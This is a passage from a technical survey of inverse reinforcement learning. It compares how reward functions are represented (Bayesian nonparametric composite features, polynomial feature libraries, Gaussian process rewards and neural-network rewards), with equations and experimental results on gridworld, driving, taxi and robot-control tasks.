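There are too many possibilities to calculate this for each one, so BNP-FIRL uses Markov chain Monte Carlo, a random walk through the possible rewards that spends more time at the more probable ones.

Each sweep of the walk goes through the current reward piece by piece. It resamples the switches, then the negations, and then which atomic features belong to which composites. It also proposes brand-new composites with random contents and weights, and it accepts a proposal with probability

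min( 1, likelihood with the new composites / likelihood without them ).

The walk always accepts a proposal that makes the demonstrations more probable. If a proposal makes them half as probable, the walk accepts it half the time. Occasionally accepting a worse proposal helps the walk leave a mediocre set of features. Finally, the sweep makes a small random change to each weight and accepts or rejects the change by a similar rule.

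Most of the computation goes into Q\*, because whenever a step changes the reward, the algorithm has to solve the planning problem again to compute the new probability of the demonstrations. With 128 atomic features and four composites, a sweep considers up to 1,284 changes, although many, such as flipping the negation of an unused feature, have no effect on the reward.

The walk produces a collection of sampled rewards, which Choi and Kim average to get the reward the agent acts on. They cannot average the features, because the number of features varies between samples, so they show those from the most probable sample. The printed formulas are therefore not quite the reward that produced the main results. Budhraja and Oates say that the average matches the expert's actions significantly better than the most probable sample does. They improved the match further by feeding the sampled rewards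 into a small neural network instead of averaging them, but this took more computation and no longer gave an explicit formula.

### The objectworld results

When an optimal expert gave the objectworld demonstrations, BNP-FIRL had a lower expected value difference than FIRL and about the same difference as GPIRL, which models the reward with a Gaussian process instead of explicit features. When the expert chose a random action 20 percent of the time, BNP-FIRL had a lower difference than both. Choi and Kim suggest that BNP-FIRL's likelihood handles noisy behavior particularly well, but they did not test the likelihood separately from the rest of the method.

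In one 32 by 32 world, BNP-FIRL found four composite features, whereas FIRL produced 21.

| Weight | Composite feature |
|---|---|
| 8.61 | Near color 1 and near color 2 |
| −11.53 | Near color 1 and not near color 2 |
| −7.29 | Near color 1, not near color 2, and less than 9 from color 3 |
| 0.51 | Not less than 9 from color 3 |

The first two rows give the structure of the true reward, but the other two include color 3, which is a distractor. The weights for a cell near color 1 alone sum to −18.82 when color 3 is close and −11.02 when it is not, although the true reward is −2 in both cases. The learned reward still ranks the three types of cell correctly. The large numbers are harmless because they only reflect scale, but rescaling cannot remove the dependence on color 3.

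### Overlapping features and separate regions

Choi and Kim attribute BNP-FIRL's advantage over FIRL mainly to its overlapping features. In BNP-FIRL, several composite features can be true of the same state, and their weights add up. FIRL's features are the leaves of a tree, so exactly one is true of each state.

This matters most when a reward has several independent parts. If ten yes-or-no conditions each add their own amount to the reward, a weighted sum needs ten terms, while a tree needs a separate leaf for every combination that has a different total, which can mean 2¹⁰ = 1,024 leaves. The tree also uses the demonstrations less efficiently. If each condition holds half the time, half of the data helps estimate each weight in the sum, but only about a thousandth helps estimate the reward at each leaf.

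Overlap can't fully explain the objectworld result, because a tree with three leaves can represent the true reward exactly. FIRL's 21 features must come at least partly from how it fits the tree. One plausible cause is that FIRL fits the tree to the reward from the optimization step, which may contain irregularities that the true reward doesn't have in places where demonstrations are scarce.

Overlapping features also have a drawback, because different lists of features can describe the same reward. The objectworld reward can be written as −2f₁ + 3f₁f₂ or as "1 if near both, −2 if near color 1 only". A weight in an overlapping list can therefore only be interpreted together with the weights of the features that overlap with its own. For example, the −7.29 in the table must be added to the −11.53 above it.

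### Highway and taxi results

For the highway task, Choi and Kim used the driver who slows down near police as the expert. They used 31 atomic features: four for speed, three for lane and 24 for the distance to the nearest vehicle of each type. Given 200 steps of driving, BNP-FIRL did better than FIRL and slightly worse than GPIRL.

The more demanding test used GPS records of San Francisco taxis. Choi and Kim selected 500 trips by ten taxis, covering 1,137 miles, and matched them to a map of 20,531 road segments. The atomic features described the type of road, the speed limit, the number of lanes, one-way streets and the angle of each turn. Each trip had its own destination, but all trips shared the same features and weights. The methods predicted trips held out from training. Turn accuracy measures correct choices at intersections, and route accuracy is the share of the distance on the correct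 roads.

| Method | Turn accuracy | Route accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 77.06% | 32.91% |
| Weights set by counting features | 83.79% | 43.42% |
| Maximum-entropy IRL | 80.27% | 42.80% |
| Bayesian IRL on the atomic features | 84.97% | 46.87% |
| BNP-FIRL, most probable sample | 86.22% | 48.42% |
| BNP-FIRL, average | 86.28% | 48.70% |

BNP-FIRL is best compared with Bayesian IRL on the atomic features, which uses a similar model of the driver but a plain weighted sum. Composite features add 1.3 points to turn accuracy and 1.8 to route accuracy, a small gain next to the 14 points of route accuracy that Bayesian IRL had already gained over the shortest path. Most of a taxi driver's preference among roads seems to be close to linear in the atomic features. FIRL and GPIRL are missing from the comparison because Choi and Kim could not easily adapt them to trips with different destinations.

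BNP-FIRL described the drivers with nine overlapping features. Going straight on a one-way highway with a speed limit above 40 mph has a total penalty of 1.65, with 1.38 for the speed limit and 0.27 for the highway. A hard left from the same road adds three more penalties, for a total of 6.27. Going straight on a one-way primary street with a limit of 20 to 30 mph has a penalty of only 0.23.

Choi and Kim attribute the apparent dislike of highways to the short trips, which averaged 2.27 miles. Segment length may also contribute. The model assigns a penalty to each road segment, but the atomic features they list do not include its length. If highway segments tend to be longer, part of the "highway" penalty may reflect distance.

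### Polynomial features for continuous states

Conjunctions suit yes-or-no features, but a robot's state usually consists of continuous quantities such as joint angles and velocities. Dividing each quantity into intervals requires arbitrary boundaries, and the number of intervals grows quickly. *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki, 2024) instead starts with a library of polynomial terms and keeps the ones that seem relevant.

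For a state with d variables, the library contains each variable sᵢ and each product sᵢsⱼ, including the squares. This gives d + d(d + 1)/2 candidate features, or 14 for four variables.

They justify this choice by what happens when a learner matches the expert's feature expectations. Matching the first-degree terms gives the two the same average state, E[s]. Matching the second-degree terms gives them the same E[sᵢsⱼ]. The covariance of two variables, which measures how they vary together, is

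cov(sᵢ, sⱼ) = E[sᵢsⱼ] − E[sᵢ]E[sⱼ].

Both terms on the right now match, so the covariances do too. If the expert's pole leans to s = −1 half the time and to s = +1 the other half, while the learner's pole stays at s = 0, the average of s is 0 for both and cannot distinguish them. The average of s² can, because it is 1 for the expert and 0 for the learner.

Means and covariances don't determine the whole distribution, however. A pole that spends half its time at 0 and a quarter at each of −1.41 and +1.41 has the same mean and variance as the expert's. A quadratic reward therefore gives the two the same score, but a reward that penalizes any lean beyond 1.2 gives them different scores. Matching these features guarantees matching performance only when the true reward is quadratic.

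### Scoring and dropping candidates

Using the full library risks chance correlations, so Baimukashev and colleagues select features before they learn any weights. They start from the maximum-entropy model, under which a trajectory's log-probability is its total reward minus a constant. If the model is right, a feature that matters to the reward should help predict how probable a trajectory is. The true probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them from the demonstrations. It places a small bell curve around every demonstrated state and adds the curves together, so the density is high where the expert spends a lot of time. A trajectory's estimated probability is the product of the densities at its states.

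For each candidate, the method then computes the correlation r between the candidate's total along a trajectory and that trajectory's estimated log-probability. It ranks the candidates by the F-statistic, a standard measure of the strength of a straight-line relationship:

F = r²(N − 2) / (1 − r²),

where N is the number of trajectories. With 200 trajectories, a correlation of 0.1 gives F = 2 and a correlation of 0.5 gives F = 66. The method keeps the highest-ranked candidates and learns their weights by maximum-entropy IRL. Each candidate needs only one test, so doubling the library merely doubles the work of selection.

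This procedure treats common states as rewarding, which is reasonable when the task is to keep a pole upright but would be misleading if the expert's goal were a brief, rare event. Starting positions also affect how common a trajectory looks, regardless of what the expert wants. Because the test evaluates each candidate feature separately, it can miss a feature that is useful only in combination with another, or keep two that carry nearly the same information.

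### Results on control tasks

Baimukashev and colleagues tried the method on three standard simulated tasks: swinging up a pendulum, balancing a pole on a cart (CartPole) and swinging a two-link arm above a given height (Acrobot). The demonstrations came from policies trained on the true reward. The table shows the average true reward of each learned policy; higher is better.

| Reward features | Pendulum | CartPole | Acrobot |
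|---|---|---|---|
| State variables only | −467.78 | 8.4 | −500 |
| All candidates | −220.81 | 114.71 | −132.32 |
| Hand-picked | −214.13 | 92.86 | −500 |
| Selected automatically | −216.84 | 454.9 | −134.64 |
| Benchmark trained on the true reward | −156.99 | 500 | −73.50 |

The second-degree terms help, since the state variables alone failed on all three tasks. Selecting features from the library helped a lot on CartPole. On the other two tasks, the full library did about as well as the selected features, though selection brought the learner's distribution of states closer to the expert's.

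Baimukashev and colleagues overstate their Acrobot result when they describe their results as reaching the benchmark on every task. An Acrobot policy loses one point per step until it succeeds, so the learned policy took about 1.8 times as long as the benchmark. The pendulum task also favors a quadratic library, because its true reward is a negative sum of squares.

A follow-up, *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (Baimukashev, Alcan and colleagues, 2024), moved to simulated walking and running robots with 11 to 27 state variables. It added third-degree terms, which also match the skewness of the distributions. For the 17 variables of HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, a full library of terms up to third degree has 1,139 entries. The follow-up estimated a trajectory's probability from pairs of consecutive states instead of treating the states as independent.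 For contrast, it also added poor trajectories from barely trained policies and labeled them improbable. Because of these added trajectories, it needed a simulator to select features as well as to learn weights.

The final rewards had between 10 and 20 parameters. On HalfCheetah, the learned policy earned 5,514, compared with 6,806 for the expert and 4,923 for a policy trained on a reward that used only the state variables. On Walker2d, a two-legged walker, the learned policy earned 3,108, the expert 4,242 and the state-only policy 1,157. The method also beat two adversarial methods that represent the reward as a neural network with 609 parameters. These comparisons used at most 150 demonstrations, and Baimukashev and colleagues note that adversarial methods need a lot of data to do well. Across 150 HalfCheetah trajectories, the total learned reward and the total true reward had a correlation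 of 0.78.

All of these demonstrations came from trained policies in simulation. The method has not yet been tested with human demonstrators, real robots or camera images, where the value of a single pixel and its square would carry very little information.

### What the designer still has to supply

FIRL and BNP-FIRL need a list of atomic features, and the polynomial methods need suitable state variables and a family of functions to apply to them. Arora and Doshi note that methods such as FIRL and BNP-FIRL work only where the supplied feature space can express the reward well enough. Hahn and Zoubir (2017), in *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature and Policy Learning for Decision-Making*, call the BNP-FIRL approach feature selection rather than feature learning because its inputs are already known. They are right about the inputs, but the label understates the role of the conjunctions built from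 them, which are new functions.

A polynomial library depends just as much on the choice of variables, although it looks more automatic. In the objectworld, a polynomial in the agent's row and column would contain no information about where the objects are. It might fit one layout, but it would be useless once the objects moved. For the running robots, the true reward depends on distance traveled and motor effort. Neither was among the state variables, but velocities and joint angles turned out to be workable substitutes.

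A partial exception is *Compatible Reward Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017), which generates its own basis functions. If a policy is optimal, no small change to its parameters can increase its total reward, so the gradient of the total reward with respect to those parameters is zero. For a fixed policy, this condition is linear in the reward, so the rewards that satisfy it form a linear space, and the algorithm computes functions that span it. The designer doesn't have to choose features for the reward, but still has to choose how to parameterize the policy.

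More recently, *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recovered features and weights together for a reward that changes over time. Suppose an animal sometimes wants water and sometimes wants to go home. If each moment's reward is one row of a table, every row is a mixture of the same two features, and the table has rank 2. Searching for a low-rank table can therefore recover the features without a list of candidates. In a simulated test with "home" and "water" features, this worked better than an earlier method, whose result was noisier. But many different pairs of features produce the same table, so the test had to align the recovered pair with the true one before comparing them, which requires already knowing the true features.

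Other current work still relies on a designer. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) uses a weighted sum and puts any non-linearity into the terms, partly because its method for learning the weights from people's preferences makes sense only for linear rewards. Bewley and Lecue's *Interpretable Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Tree-Structured Reward Functions* also learns from preferences instead of demonstrations, but keeps FIRL's separate regions. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2025) starts from demonstrations, but a language model writes the reward as program code, so the reward's components come largely from the model's training instead of a designer's list.

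## Gaussian process rewards

FIRL, BNP-FIRL and the polynomial methods all restrict the reward to formulas of a particular type. A Gaussian process relies on the looser assumption that states with similar features tend to have similar rewards. It can therefore represent how two colors interact in the objectworld without anyone supplying or searching for the product f₁f₂.

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. At any finite set of inputs, the function's values have a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and a formula called the kernel sets how strongly the values at two inputs vary together. A common kernel for states x and x′ is

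k(x, x′) = β exp( −½ Σₖ λₖ (xₖ − x′ₖ)² ),

where xₖ is the value of feature k, β sets how widely rewards vary overall, and λₖ sets how quickly similarity falls off as feature k changes. With a single feature and β = λ = 1, the rewards of two states have a correlation of 0.88 if their features differ by 0.5, 0.61 if they differ by 1, and 0.01 if they differ by 3.

In ordinary regression, a Gaussian process uses measurements of a function at a few inputs to predict its values elsewhere, with uncertainty that grows with distance from the measurements. IRL has no measurements of the rewards, only indirect evidence from the expert's actions, so the algorithm has to infer both the rewards and the kernel from those actions.

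### How GPIRL learns rewards and relevance together

Levine and colleagues designed GPIRL (Gaussian process IRL) to do this. It picks a set of points in feature space and treats the rewards u at those points as unknowns, along with the kernel settings θ (β and all the λₖ). It then maximizes

log P(demonstrations | r) + log P(u | θ) + log P(θ),

where r is the reward of every state, filled in from u by the Gaussian process.

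The first term is the maximum-entropy likelihood, in a form that scores one action at a time:

log P(demonstrations | r) = Σ [ Q(s, a) − V(s) ], with V(s) = log Σₐ exp Q(s, a).

Q(s, a) is the reward of s plus the discounted V of the states that follow action a. This model allows for mistakes in the demonstrations, so an occasional one does not force a strange reward, as it can in FIRL.

The second term is the Gaussian process prior. If K is the table of kernel values between all pairs of points, then, apart from a constant,

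log P(u | θ) = −½ uᵀK⁻¹u − ½ log |K|.

Two states are enough to show what this does. Let β = 1 and let ρ be the correlation the kernel assigns to the pair. The prior's score depends on whether their rewards agree:

| Correlation ρ | Rewards 1 and 1 | Rewards 1 and −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| 0.5 | −0.52 | −1.86 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 | −9.17 |

As the kernel similarity between the two states increases, the score improves if their rewards are equal and gets much worse if their rewards are opposite.

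GPIRL discards distractors by adjusting each feature's relevance weight, λₖ. Suppose two cells in the objectworld differ only in their distance to color 3 and appear equally good from the demonstrations. Lowering λ for color 3 makes the cells more alike and raises the score. If two other cells differ only in their distance to color 1, and the expert seeks out one and avoids the other, a larger λ for color 1 raises the score. Levine and colleagues also add a penalty, Σ log(λₖ + 1), that pushes the weights of unhelpful features toward zero. Once a feature's weight reaches zero, the learned reward cannot depend on that feature in the training grid or any other grid.

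### Inducing points

Each step of the optimization has to invert K, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of entries in u. Giving every state in a 32 by 32 grid its own entry would mean 1,024 entries, and inverting K would take about 512 times as much computation as with 128.

GPIRL therefore uses a smaller set, called inducing points, and computes the reward everywhere else as

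r(x) = Σᵢ αᵢ k(x, xᵢ), with α = K⁻¹u.

This reward is again a weighted sum of features. Each feature is a smooth bump that measures how similar a state is to one inducing point, and learning the relevance weights changes the shape of the bumps. The inducing points have to cover the feature space well enough to represent an unknown reward. In principle, a reward with two flat regions needs only two well-placed points. Levine and colleagues used every state on the demonstrated paths and added random states to reach the number they wanted.

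Inducing points make the Gaussian process computationally tractable, but planning still requires computing a new V for the whole state space whenever the reward changes.

### Abrupt changes in reward

The kernel above favors rewards that change smoothly, but the objectworld's reward jumps at a fixed distance from an object. The kernel treats a step from 2.5 to 3.5 cells away the same as a step from 10 to 11, although only the first can change the reward.

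Levine and colleagues deal with this by first passing each feature through an S-shaped curve,

w(x) = 1 / (1 + exp( −(x − m)/ℓ )),

with a center m and a width ℓ that GPIRL learns for each feature. With m = 3 and ℓ = 0.2, distances of 2.5 and 3.5 become 0.08 and 0.92, while 10 and 11 both become almost exactly 1. The warped kernel can then give nearby cells very different rewards at the threshold and nearly equal ones far from it. Each feature gets only one such curve, which suits the objectworld, where each relevant color has one threshold. A reward that jumped at several distances from the same object would fit less well.

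### Objectworld and highway results

In the objectworld tests, Levine and colleagues gave each algorithm between 4 and 128 eight-step example paths, sampled from the noisy expert of the maximum-entropy model. They compared GPIRL with FIRL, linear maximum-entropy IRL, and a version of the linear method that favors sparse weights. They also ran Abbeel and Ng's method, maximum margin planning, MMPBoost and LEARCH, which did worse. Each test used eight random training grids.

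With two colors and 16 or more examples, GPIRL's rewards consistently led to policies as good as those from the true reward, on both the training grid and new grids. Sixteen examples contain 128 observed actions on a grid of 1,024 cells. The linear methods and FIRL improved with more examples but performed worse than GPIRL throughout.

A further test fixed the number of examples at 32 and raised the number of colors from 2 to 12. With 12 inner and 12 outer colors, there are 24 distance features, 22 of them distractors. Converting the distances to yes-or-no thresholds produces 768 features. GPIRL continued to perform well as the number of distractors increased, and it did about as well with raw distances as with thresholds. The linear methods did worse with raw distances because a weighted sum of distances cannot represent even a single threshold.

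The demonstrations matched GPIRL's assumptions about how experts make mistakes, which helps to explain why FIRL did poorly. The linear maximum-entropy method had the same advantage, though, so it did worse than GPIRL mainly because its reward is linear. In Choi and Kim's later comparison, BNP-FIRL beat GPIRL when the expert sometimes acted at random, which suggests that GPIRL is less robust to other kinds of mistakes.

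The highway tests used the fast driver who slows down near police. With yes-or-no features and synthetic demonstrations, GPIRL was modestly better than the other methods on the training highways, but much better on new ones. This suggests that the other methods relied on the wrong features.

Levine and colleagues then repeated the test with 2 to 16 human demonstrations. GPIRL again recovered the intended behavior more accurately than the other methods, and did about as well as with synthetic demonstrations. This is good evidence that its model tolerates human error, but not that it can recover a person's own preferences, because the driver was acting out the police rule. That rule supplied the true reward needed to score the result.

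Levine and colleagues acknowledge that they chose these tasks to be hard for linear methods. They expect linear maximum-entropy IRL to do about as well as GPIRL when the reward is a weighted sum of the available features.

### How the optimization can fail

Learning the kernel makes the problem non-convex, so GPIRL can converge to a mediocre local optimum. The warped kernel makes this more likely. When the width ℓ of an S-curve is small, moving its center m slightly has almost no effect on the score, so a curve that has sharpened in the wrong place tends to stay there. Levine and colleagues had to restart the search from several random settings to find a good solution consistently.

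The prior also has a degenerate solution. If both rewards in the two-state example shrink to zero, the term −½uᵀK⁻¹u disappears, leaving −½ log(1 − ρ²), which is 0.83 at ρ = 0.9, 1.96 at ρ = 0.99, and grows without bound as ρ approaches 1. A reward of zero everywhere, with a kernel that ignores every feature, would then get the best possible score. As Levine and colleagues explain, this does not happen in ordinary regression, where noisy measurements stop the outputs from collapsing to zero.

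GPIRL uses two safeguards to stop inducing points from becoming perfectly correlated. It treats their positions as slightly uncertain, which keeps the correlation ρ between any two of them below 1 as long as at least one feature has some weight. It also subtracts a penalty of ½ tr(K⁻²), which is half the sum of the squared entries of K⁻¹. As ρ approaches 1, this penalty grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ)², much faster than the logarithmic term it must outweigh.

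Regions that the expert avoided pose a different problem. Far from every inducing point, the bumps fade out and the predicted reward returns to zero, whether the place is harmless or disastrous. Random inducing points help only if the demonstrations contain information about those places, and good demonstrations rarely go near them. Lee, Choi and Oh add negative demonstrations, which show what not to do, and use a modified Gaussian process that can learn from both kinds.

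### Continuous control

GPIRL has to plan over the entire state space, which is feasible for a grid but not for a robot arm. An arm with four joints has eight state variables, an angle and a velocity for each joint. Dividing each variable into only ten intervals gives 100 million states.

*Continuous Inverse Optimal Control with Locally Optimal Examples* (Levine and Koltun, 2012) avoids the problem by looking only at the neighborhood of each demonstration. (Inverse optimal control is another name for IRL.) Under the maximum-entropy model, the probability of a demonstration depends on how its total reward compares with that of every other possible path. Levine and Koltun approximate the total reward near the demonstration by a quadratic function, which turns the sum over all paths into a Gaussian integral with a known answer.

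Suppose the demonstration consists of a single action. Let g be the slope of the total reward at that action, and let c be how sharply the reward curves downward there. The approximate log-likelihood is

−g²/(2c) + ½ log c − ½ log 2π.

The score is highest when the demonstrated action is at the top of a sharp peak. With a curvature of c = 4, a slope of g = 2 puts the peak 0.5 away from the demonstrated action and lowers the score by 0.5. For a sequence of actions, g becomes a vector and c a matrix. If the algorithm also treats the robot's dynamics as linear near the path, the amount of computation grows in proportion to the path's length.

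Levine and Koltun's method assumes only that small changes would not improve the demonstration. They give the example of a driver who takes every turn perfectly but follows a poor route. A method that assumes global optimality has to find a reward that explains the route as well. In a navigation test with only locally optimal demonstrations, their method converged to the right policy and ordinary maximum-entropy IRL did not.

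On simulated arms with two to eight joints, a linear reward and a Gaussian process reward both worked when given 25 bump-shaped features whose weighted sum could express the true reward. When the features were only the coordinates of the arm's tip, only the Gaussian process version succeeded. The quality of the learned rewards did not fall appreciably as joints were added, whereas maximum-entropy IRL on a grid was intractable beyond two joints. In a navigation task with good linear features, the linear version needed fewer examples.

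The Gaussian process version also learned from people driving a simulated car with continuous steering, gas and brakes. They gave sixteen 13-second examples of an aggressive driver who cut off other cars, an evasive driver and a tailgater. The table compares the learned driving with human drives that Levine and Koltun held back from training. The times measure how long the car was within two car lengths of another vehicle.

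| Style | Driver | Average speed | Time behind | Time in front |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | Learned | 158.1 km/h | 3.5 s | 12.5 s |
| Aggressive | Human | 158.2 km/h | 3.5 s | 16.7 s |
| Evasive | Learned | 150.1 km/h | 7.2 s | 3.7 s |
| Evasive | Human | 149.5 km/h | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Tailgater | Learned | 97.5 km/h | 111.0 s | 0.0 s |
| Tailgater | Human | 115.3 km/h | 99.5 s | 7.0 s |

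The three learned styles are clearly distinct, and the first two nearly match the human speeds. The learned tailgater follows other cars more consistently than the human one, but drives 18 km/h slower.

The local approximation needs features with smooth derivatives, so it is poorly suited to yes-or-no indicators like the objectworld's. It also assumes that actions have deterministic outcomes, and it doesn't use the information in a globally optimal demonstration, such as which routes the expert could have taken but didn't.

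### Deep Gaussian processes

Relevance weights can stretch or shrink a feature, but they cannot combine several features into a new one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Deep Gaussian Process* (Jin, Damianou and colleagues, 2015) tests a case where this matters, the "binary world", a grid in which each cell is randomly red or blue. A cell's reward is 1 if exactly four of the nine cells in the 3 by 3 block centered on it are blue, −1 if exactly five are, and 0 otherwise. The features are the colors of those nine cells.

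Similarity between blocks is a poor guide to their rewards here. Changing one cell from red to blue can turn a reward of 1 into −1, while two blocks with four blue cells each can differ in eight of their nine positions and still have the same reward. All nine features matter equally, so the relevance weights have no irrelevant features to discard. GPIRL can memorize the patterns it has evidence about, but there are 126 ways to place four blue cells and another 126 ways to place five.

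Jin and colleagues stack two layers of Gaussian processes. The first maps the original features to a few new ones, and the second maps the new features to the reward. The algorithm learns both layers together from the demonstrations. If a new feature approximates the number of blue cells, blocks with the same count end up near each other, which makes the second layer's mapping easy to learn. In a plot of the learned features, states with the same reward formed clusters, although they were thoroughly mixed with other states in the original feature space.

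Both methods did reasonably well on the binary world they trained on, but the deep version did significantly better on new binary worlds. It also beat GPIRL on slightly different versions of the objectworld and the highway. The extra layer makes the exact likelihood intractable, so Jin and colleagues maximize a lower bound on it and use single best estimates of the hidden features to predict rewards.

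### Kernel rewards without a prior distribution

Some recent work uses a kernel without a probability distribution over rewards. In *Kernel Based Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games*, Anahtarci, Kariksiz and Saldi (2025) write the reward as a weighted sum of similarities to fixed anchor points, the same form as GPIRL's r(x). They study mean-field games, which model very large populations where each agent responds to the overall distribution of the others, as drivers respond to traffic.

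In their example, drivers choose between a main road and an alternative at four levels of congestion. The expert population takes the main road 85% of the time in light traffic and 20% in heavy traffic. A linear reward that adds one term for the congestion level and another for the road can't represent this reversal, for the same reason that a weighted sum can't represent the police rule. Under the linear reward, 48% of drivers take the main road in heavy traffic, and the overall policy error is 11.60%. The kernel reward reduces the error to 0.10% with 12 parameters instead of 10.

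This comparison illustrates a limit of linear rewards but is weak evidence for kernels. Anahtarci and colleagues deliberately left out the features that combine congestion with road choice, and they note that including them would have made a perfect linear fit trivial. The kernel reward has an anchor point for each of the eight combinations, so it does not need to generalize. The algorithm also received exact feature expectations instead of a limited set of demonstrations.

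Their more substantial contribution is a proof that, with a suitable fixed step size, the gradient of the likelihood goes to zero, and that when it is zero the learned policy matches the expert's feature expectations. GPIRL has no such guarantee. But Anahtarci and colleagues fix the kernel in advance, so their method avoids the local optima that come from learning it and can't discover which features matter. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to agents whose objective is their long-run average reward instead of a discounted total.

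### What a posterior over rewards adds

A Gaussian process can give a range of plausible rewards for each state, but GPIRL uses only the mean. Levine and colleagues suggested also using the uncertainty, so that an agent could avoid states where the reward is very uncertain or ask the expert for demonstrations there. The mean alone can't support either use, because it is zero both for states that the evidence shows to be neutral and for states with no evidence.

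A full posterior takes a lot of computation. BNP-FIRL samples from one, but has to solve a planning problem for each proposed change. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (2026), which still uses the objectworld as its benchmark, identifies this inner planning as the reason such sampling is slow.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, avoid repeated planning by placing the Gaussian process on the optimal values Q\*(s, a) instead of the rewards. Getting from rewards to Q\* requires planning, but getting back takes one step:

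R(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − γ E[ max over a′ of Q\*(s′, a′) ].

QVIRL uses a neural network to predict the mean and spread of each Q\* value and to assign each state-action pair a position. A kernel on those positions determines the correlations between the values. QVIRL approximates the maximum Q\* value over actions by a Gaussian so that the rewards are also Gaussian.

Bajgar and colleagues checked the posterior on 100 random 8-by-8 grids, with five demonstrations of five steps each. QVIRL's 90% intervals contained the true reward in 90.1% of states, compared with 88.8% for ValueWalk, a slow sampling method that served as the reference, and 52.1% for AVRIL, an earlier fast method that keeps a single estimate of Q\*. The simulated rewards were Gaussian and the experts' mistakes followed the standard model, so the intervals may be less accurate for human demonstrators.

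They also compared policies that maximize the average reward under the posterior with cautious policies that maximize the average reward over the worst 10% of the posterior. The table scales true returns so that a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100.

| Policy | True return | Return in the worst 10% of the posterior |
|---|---|---|
| ValueWalk, average | 75.4 | 59.9 |
| ValueWalk, cautious | 75.8 | 62.1 |
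| QVIRL, average | 70.8 | 49.0 |
| QVIRL, cautious | 66.9 | 49.7 |
| Best policy for the true reward | 100.0 | −4.1 |

Caution helped QVIRL very little in the worst cases, where the gain of 0.7 is well within the margin of error, and it lowered the true return by 3.9. The last row shows why caution can lower the true return. The truly best policy passes through states that the demonstrations never covered, so it looks dangerous when judged by the posterior alone.

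Using the posterior to choose demonstrations worked better. On the small grids, QVIRL chose starting states for up to 30 further demonstrations and learned almost as quickly as ValueWalk, while AVRIL stopped improving after about ten. On Lunar Lander, a simulated landing task with continuous states, QVIRL began with one full demonstration and requested ten-step segments starting from states it chose. It learned substantially faster this way than with random starting states.

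## Neural network rewards

A neural network can also serve as the reward function. It takes the features of a state, passes them through layers of simple non-linear units and outputs one number. It needs no kernel or inducing points, and the time it takes to compute a reward doesn't depend on the number of demonstrations used in training. However, it usually needs more demonstrations than a Gaussian process, and its weights are hard to interpret.

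### Deep maximum-entropy IRL

Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network of this kind on the maximum-entropy likelihood. Let r(s) be the network's output for state s and θ its weights. The log-probability of a demonstrated path is

log P(path) = Σₛ n(s) r(s) − log Z,

where n(s) counts the path's visits to s, and Z adds up exp(total reward) over all possible paths. If r(s) rises slightly, the first term rises at the rate n(s). The term log Z rises at the rate E[n(s)], the average number of visits to s under the model, because each path contributes to Z in proportion to its probability. The derivative with respect to r(s) is therefore n(s) − E[n(s)], and the chain rule gives the derivative with respect to the weights:

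gradient = Σₛ ( n(s) − E[n(s)] ) × ∂r(s)/∂θ.

With several demonstrations, n(s) for the expert is averaged over them. If the expert visits a cell three times per path and the learner visits it once, the cell's error signal is +2, and the network should raise its reward there. Backpropagation, the standard way of training neural networks, passes these signals back through the layers and computes how each weight should change.

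Each round of training computes the reward of every state, solves the planning problem for that reward, follows the resulting policy forward to find its expected visits to each state, and subtracts these from the expert's visits. LEARCH uses almost the same training signal, but computes it from a single planned path.

If the network has only one linear layer, then r(s) = w · φ(s) and ∂r(s)/∂w = φ(s). The gradient becomes

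Σₛ n(s) φ(s) − Σₛ E[n(s)] φ(s),

which is the expert's feature totals minus the learner's. This is the rule that Ziebart and colleagues used, so deep maximum-entropy IRL includes the linear method as a special case.

### Hidden layers as learned features

The last layer of such a network is usually linear, so the reward is still a weighted sum. The features in the sum are the outputs of the last hidden layer, which the network learns together with their weights. A common type of hidden unit outputs max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of its inputs plus a constant. One such unit is enough to supply the missing feature in the objectworld:

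R = −2f₁ + 3 max(0, f₁ + f₂ − 1).

The unit outputs 1 when a cell is near both colors and 0 otherwise, so it computes the logical "and" that FIRL and BNP-FIRL have to search for.

This unit also distinguishes the expert from the learner in the earlier case where their totals for f₁ and f₂ were identical. Its output averages ½ per step for the expert and 0 for the learner, so the gradient raises the unit's weight.

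The binary world, where the reward depends on how many of nine cells are blue, shows a larger advantage. If n is the number of blue cells, four hidden units reproduce the reward exactly:

R = max(0, n − 3) − 3 max(0, n − 4) + 3 max(0, n − 5) − max(0, n − 6).

This equals 1 when n is 4, −1 when n is 5, and 0 otherwise. Wulfmeier and colleagues estimate that a method based on conjunctions would need 512 of them, one for each pattern of colors. Although a small network can represent the reward, training may not find it because the optimization problem is not convex.

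Wulfmeier and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers on demonstrations in which 30 percent of the actions were random. In the objectworld, GPIRL learned a good reward from a few demonstrations, and the network needed more to match it. The network also overfitted slightly more as the number of distractor colors grew. In the binary world, the network clearly beat GPIRL, BNP-FIRL and the linear method, on both the training grids and new ones. Their sample reconstructions used 64 demonstrations for the objectworld and 128 for the binary world. They argue that the extra data will not matter for robots that collect it automatically, but this argument doesn't apply when a person has to give every demonstration.

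In a further test, they removed the hand-made features. The input recorded only which object, if any, was in each cell, so the network had to learn distances and neighborhoods. Its first two layers were convolutional, meaning that they applied the same 3-by-3-cell filter at every position on the map. This version needed more demonstrations than the network that had the ideal features, but with enough of them it approached that network's performance. A designer still had to supply the map as a regular grid.

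### Guided cost learning

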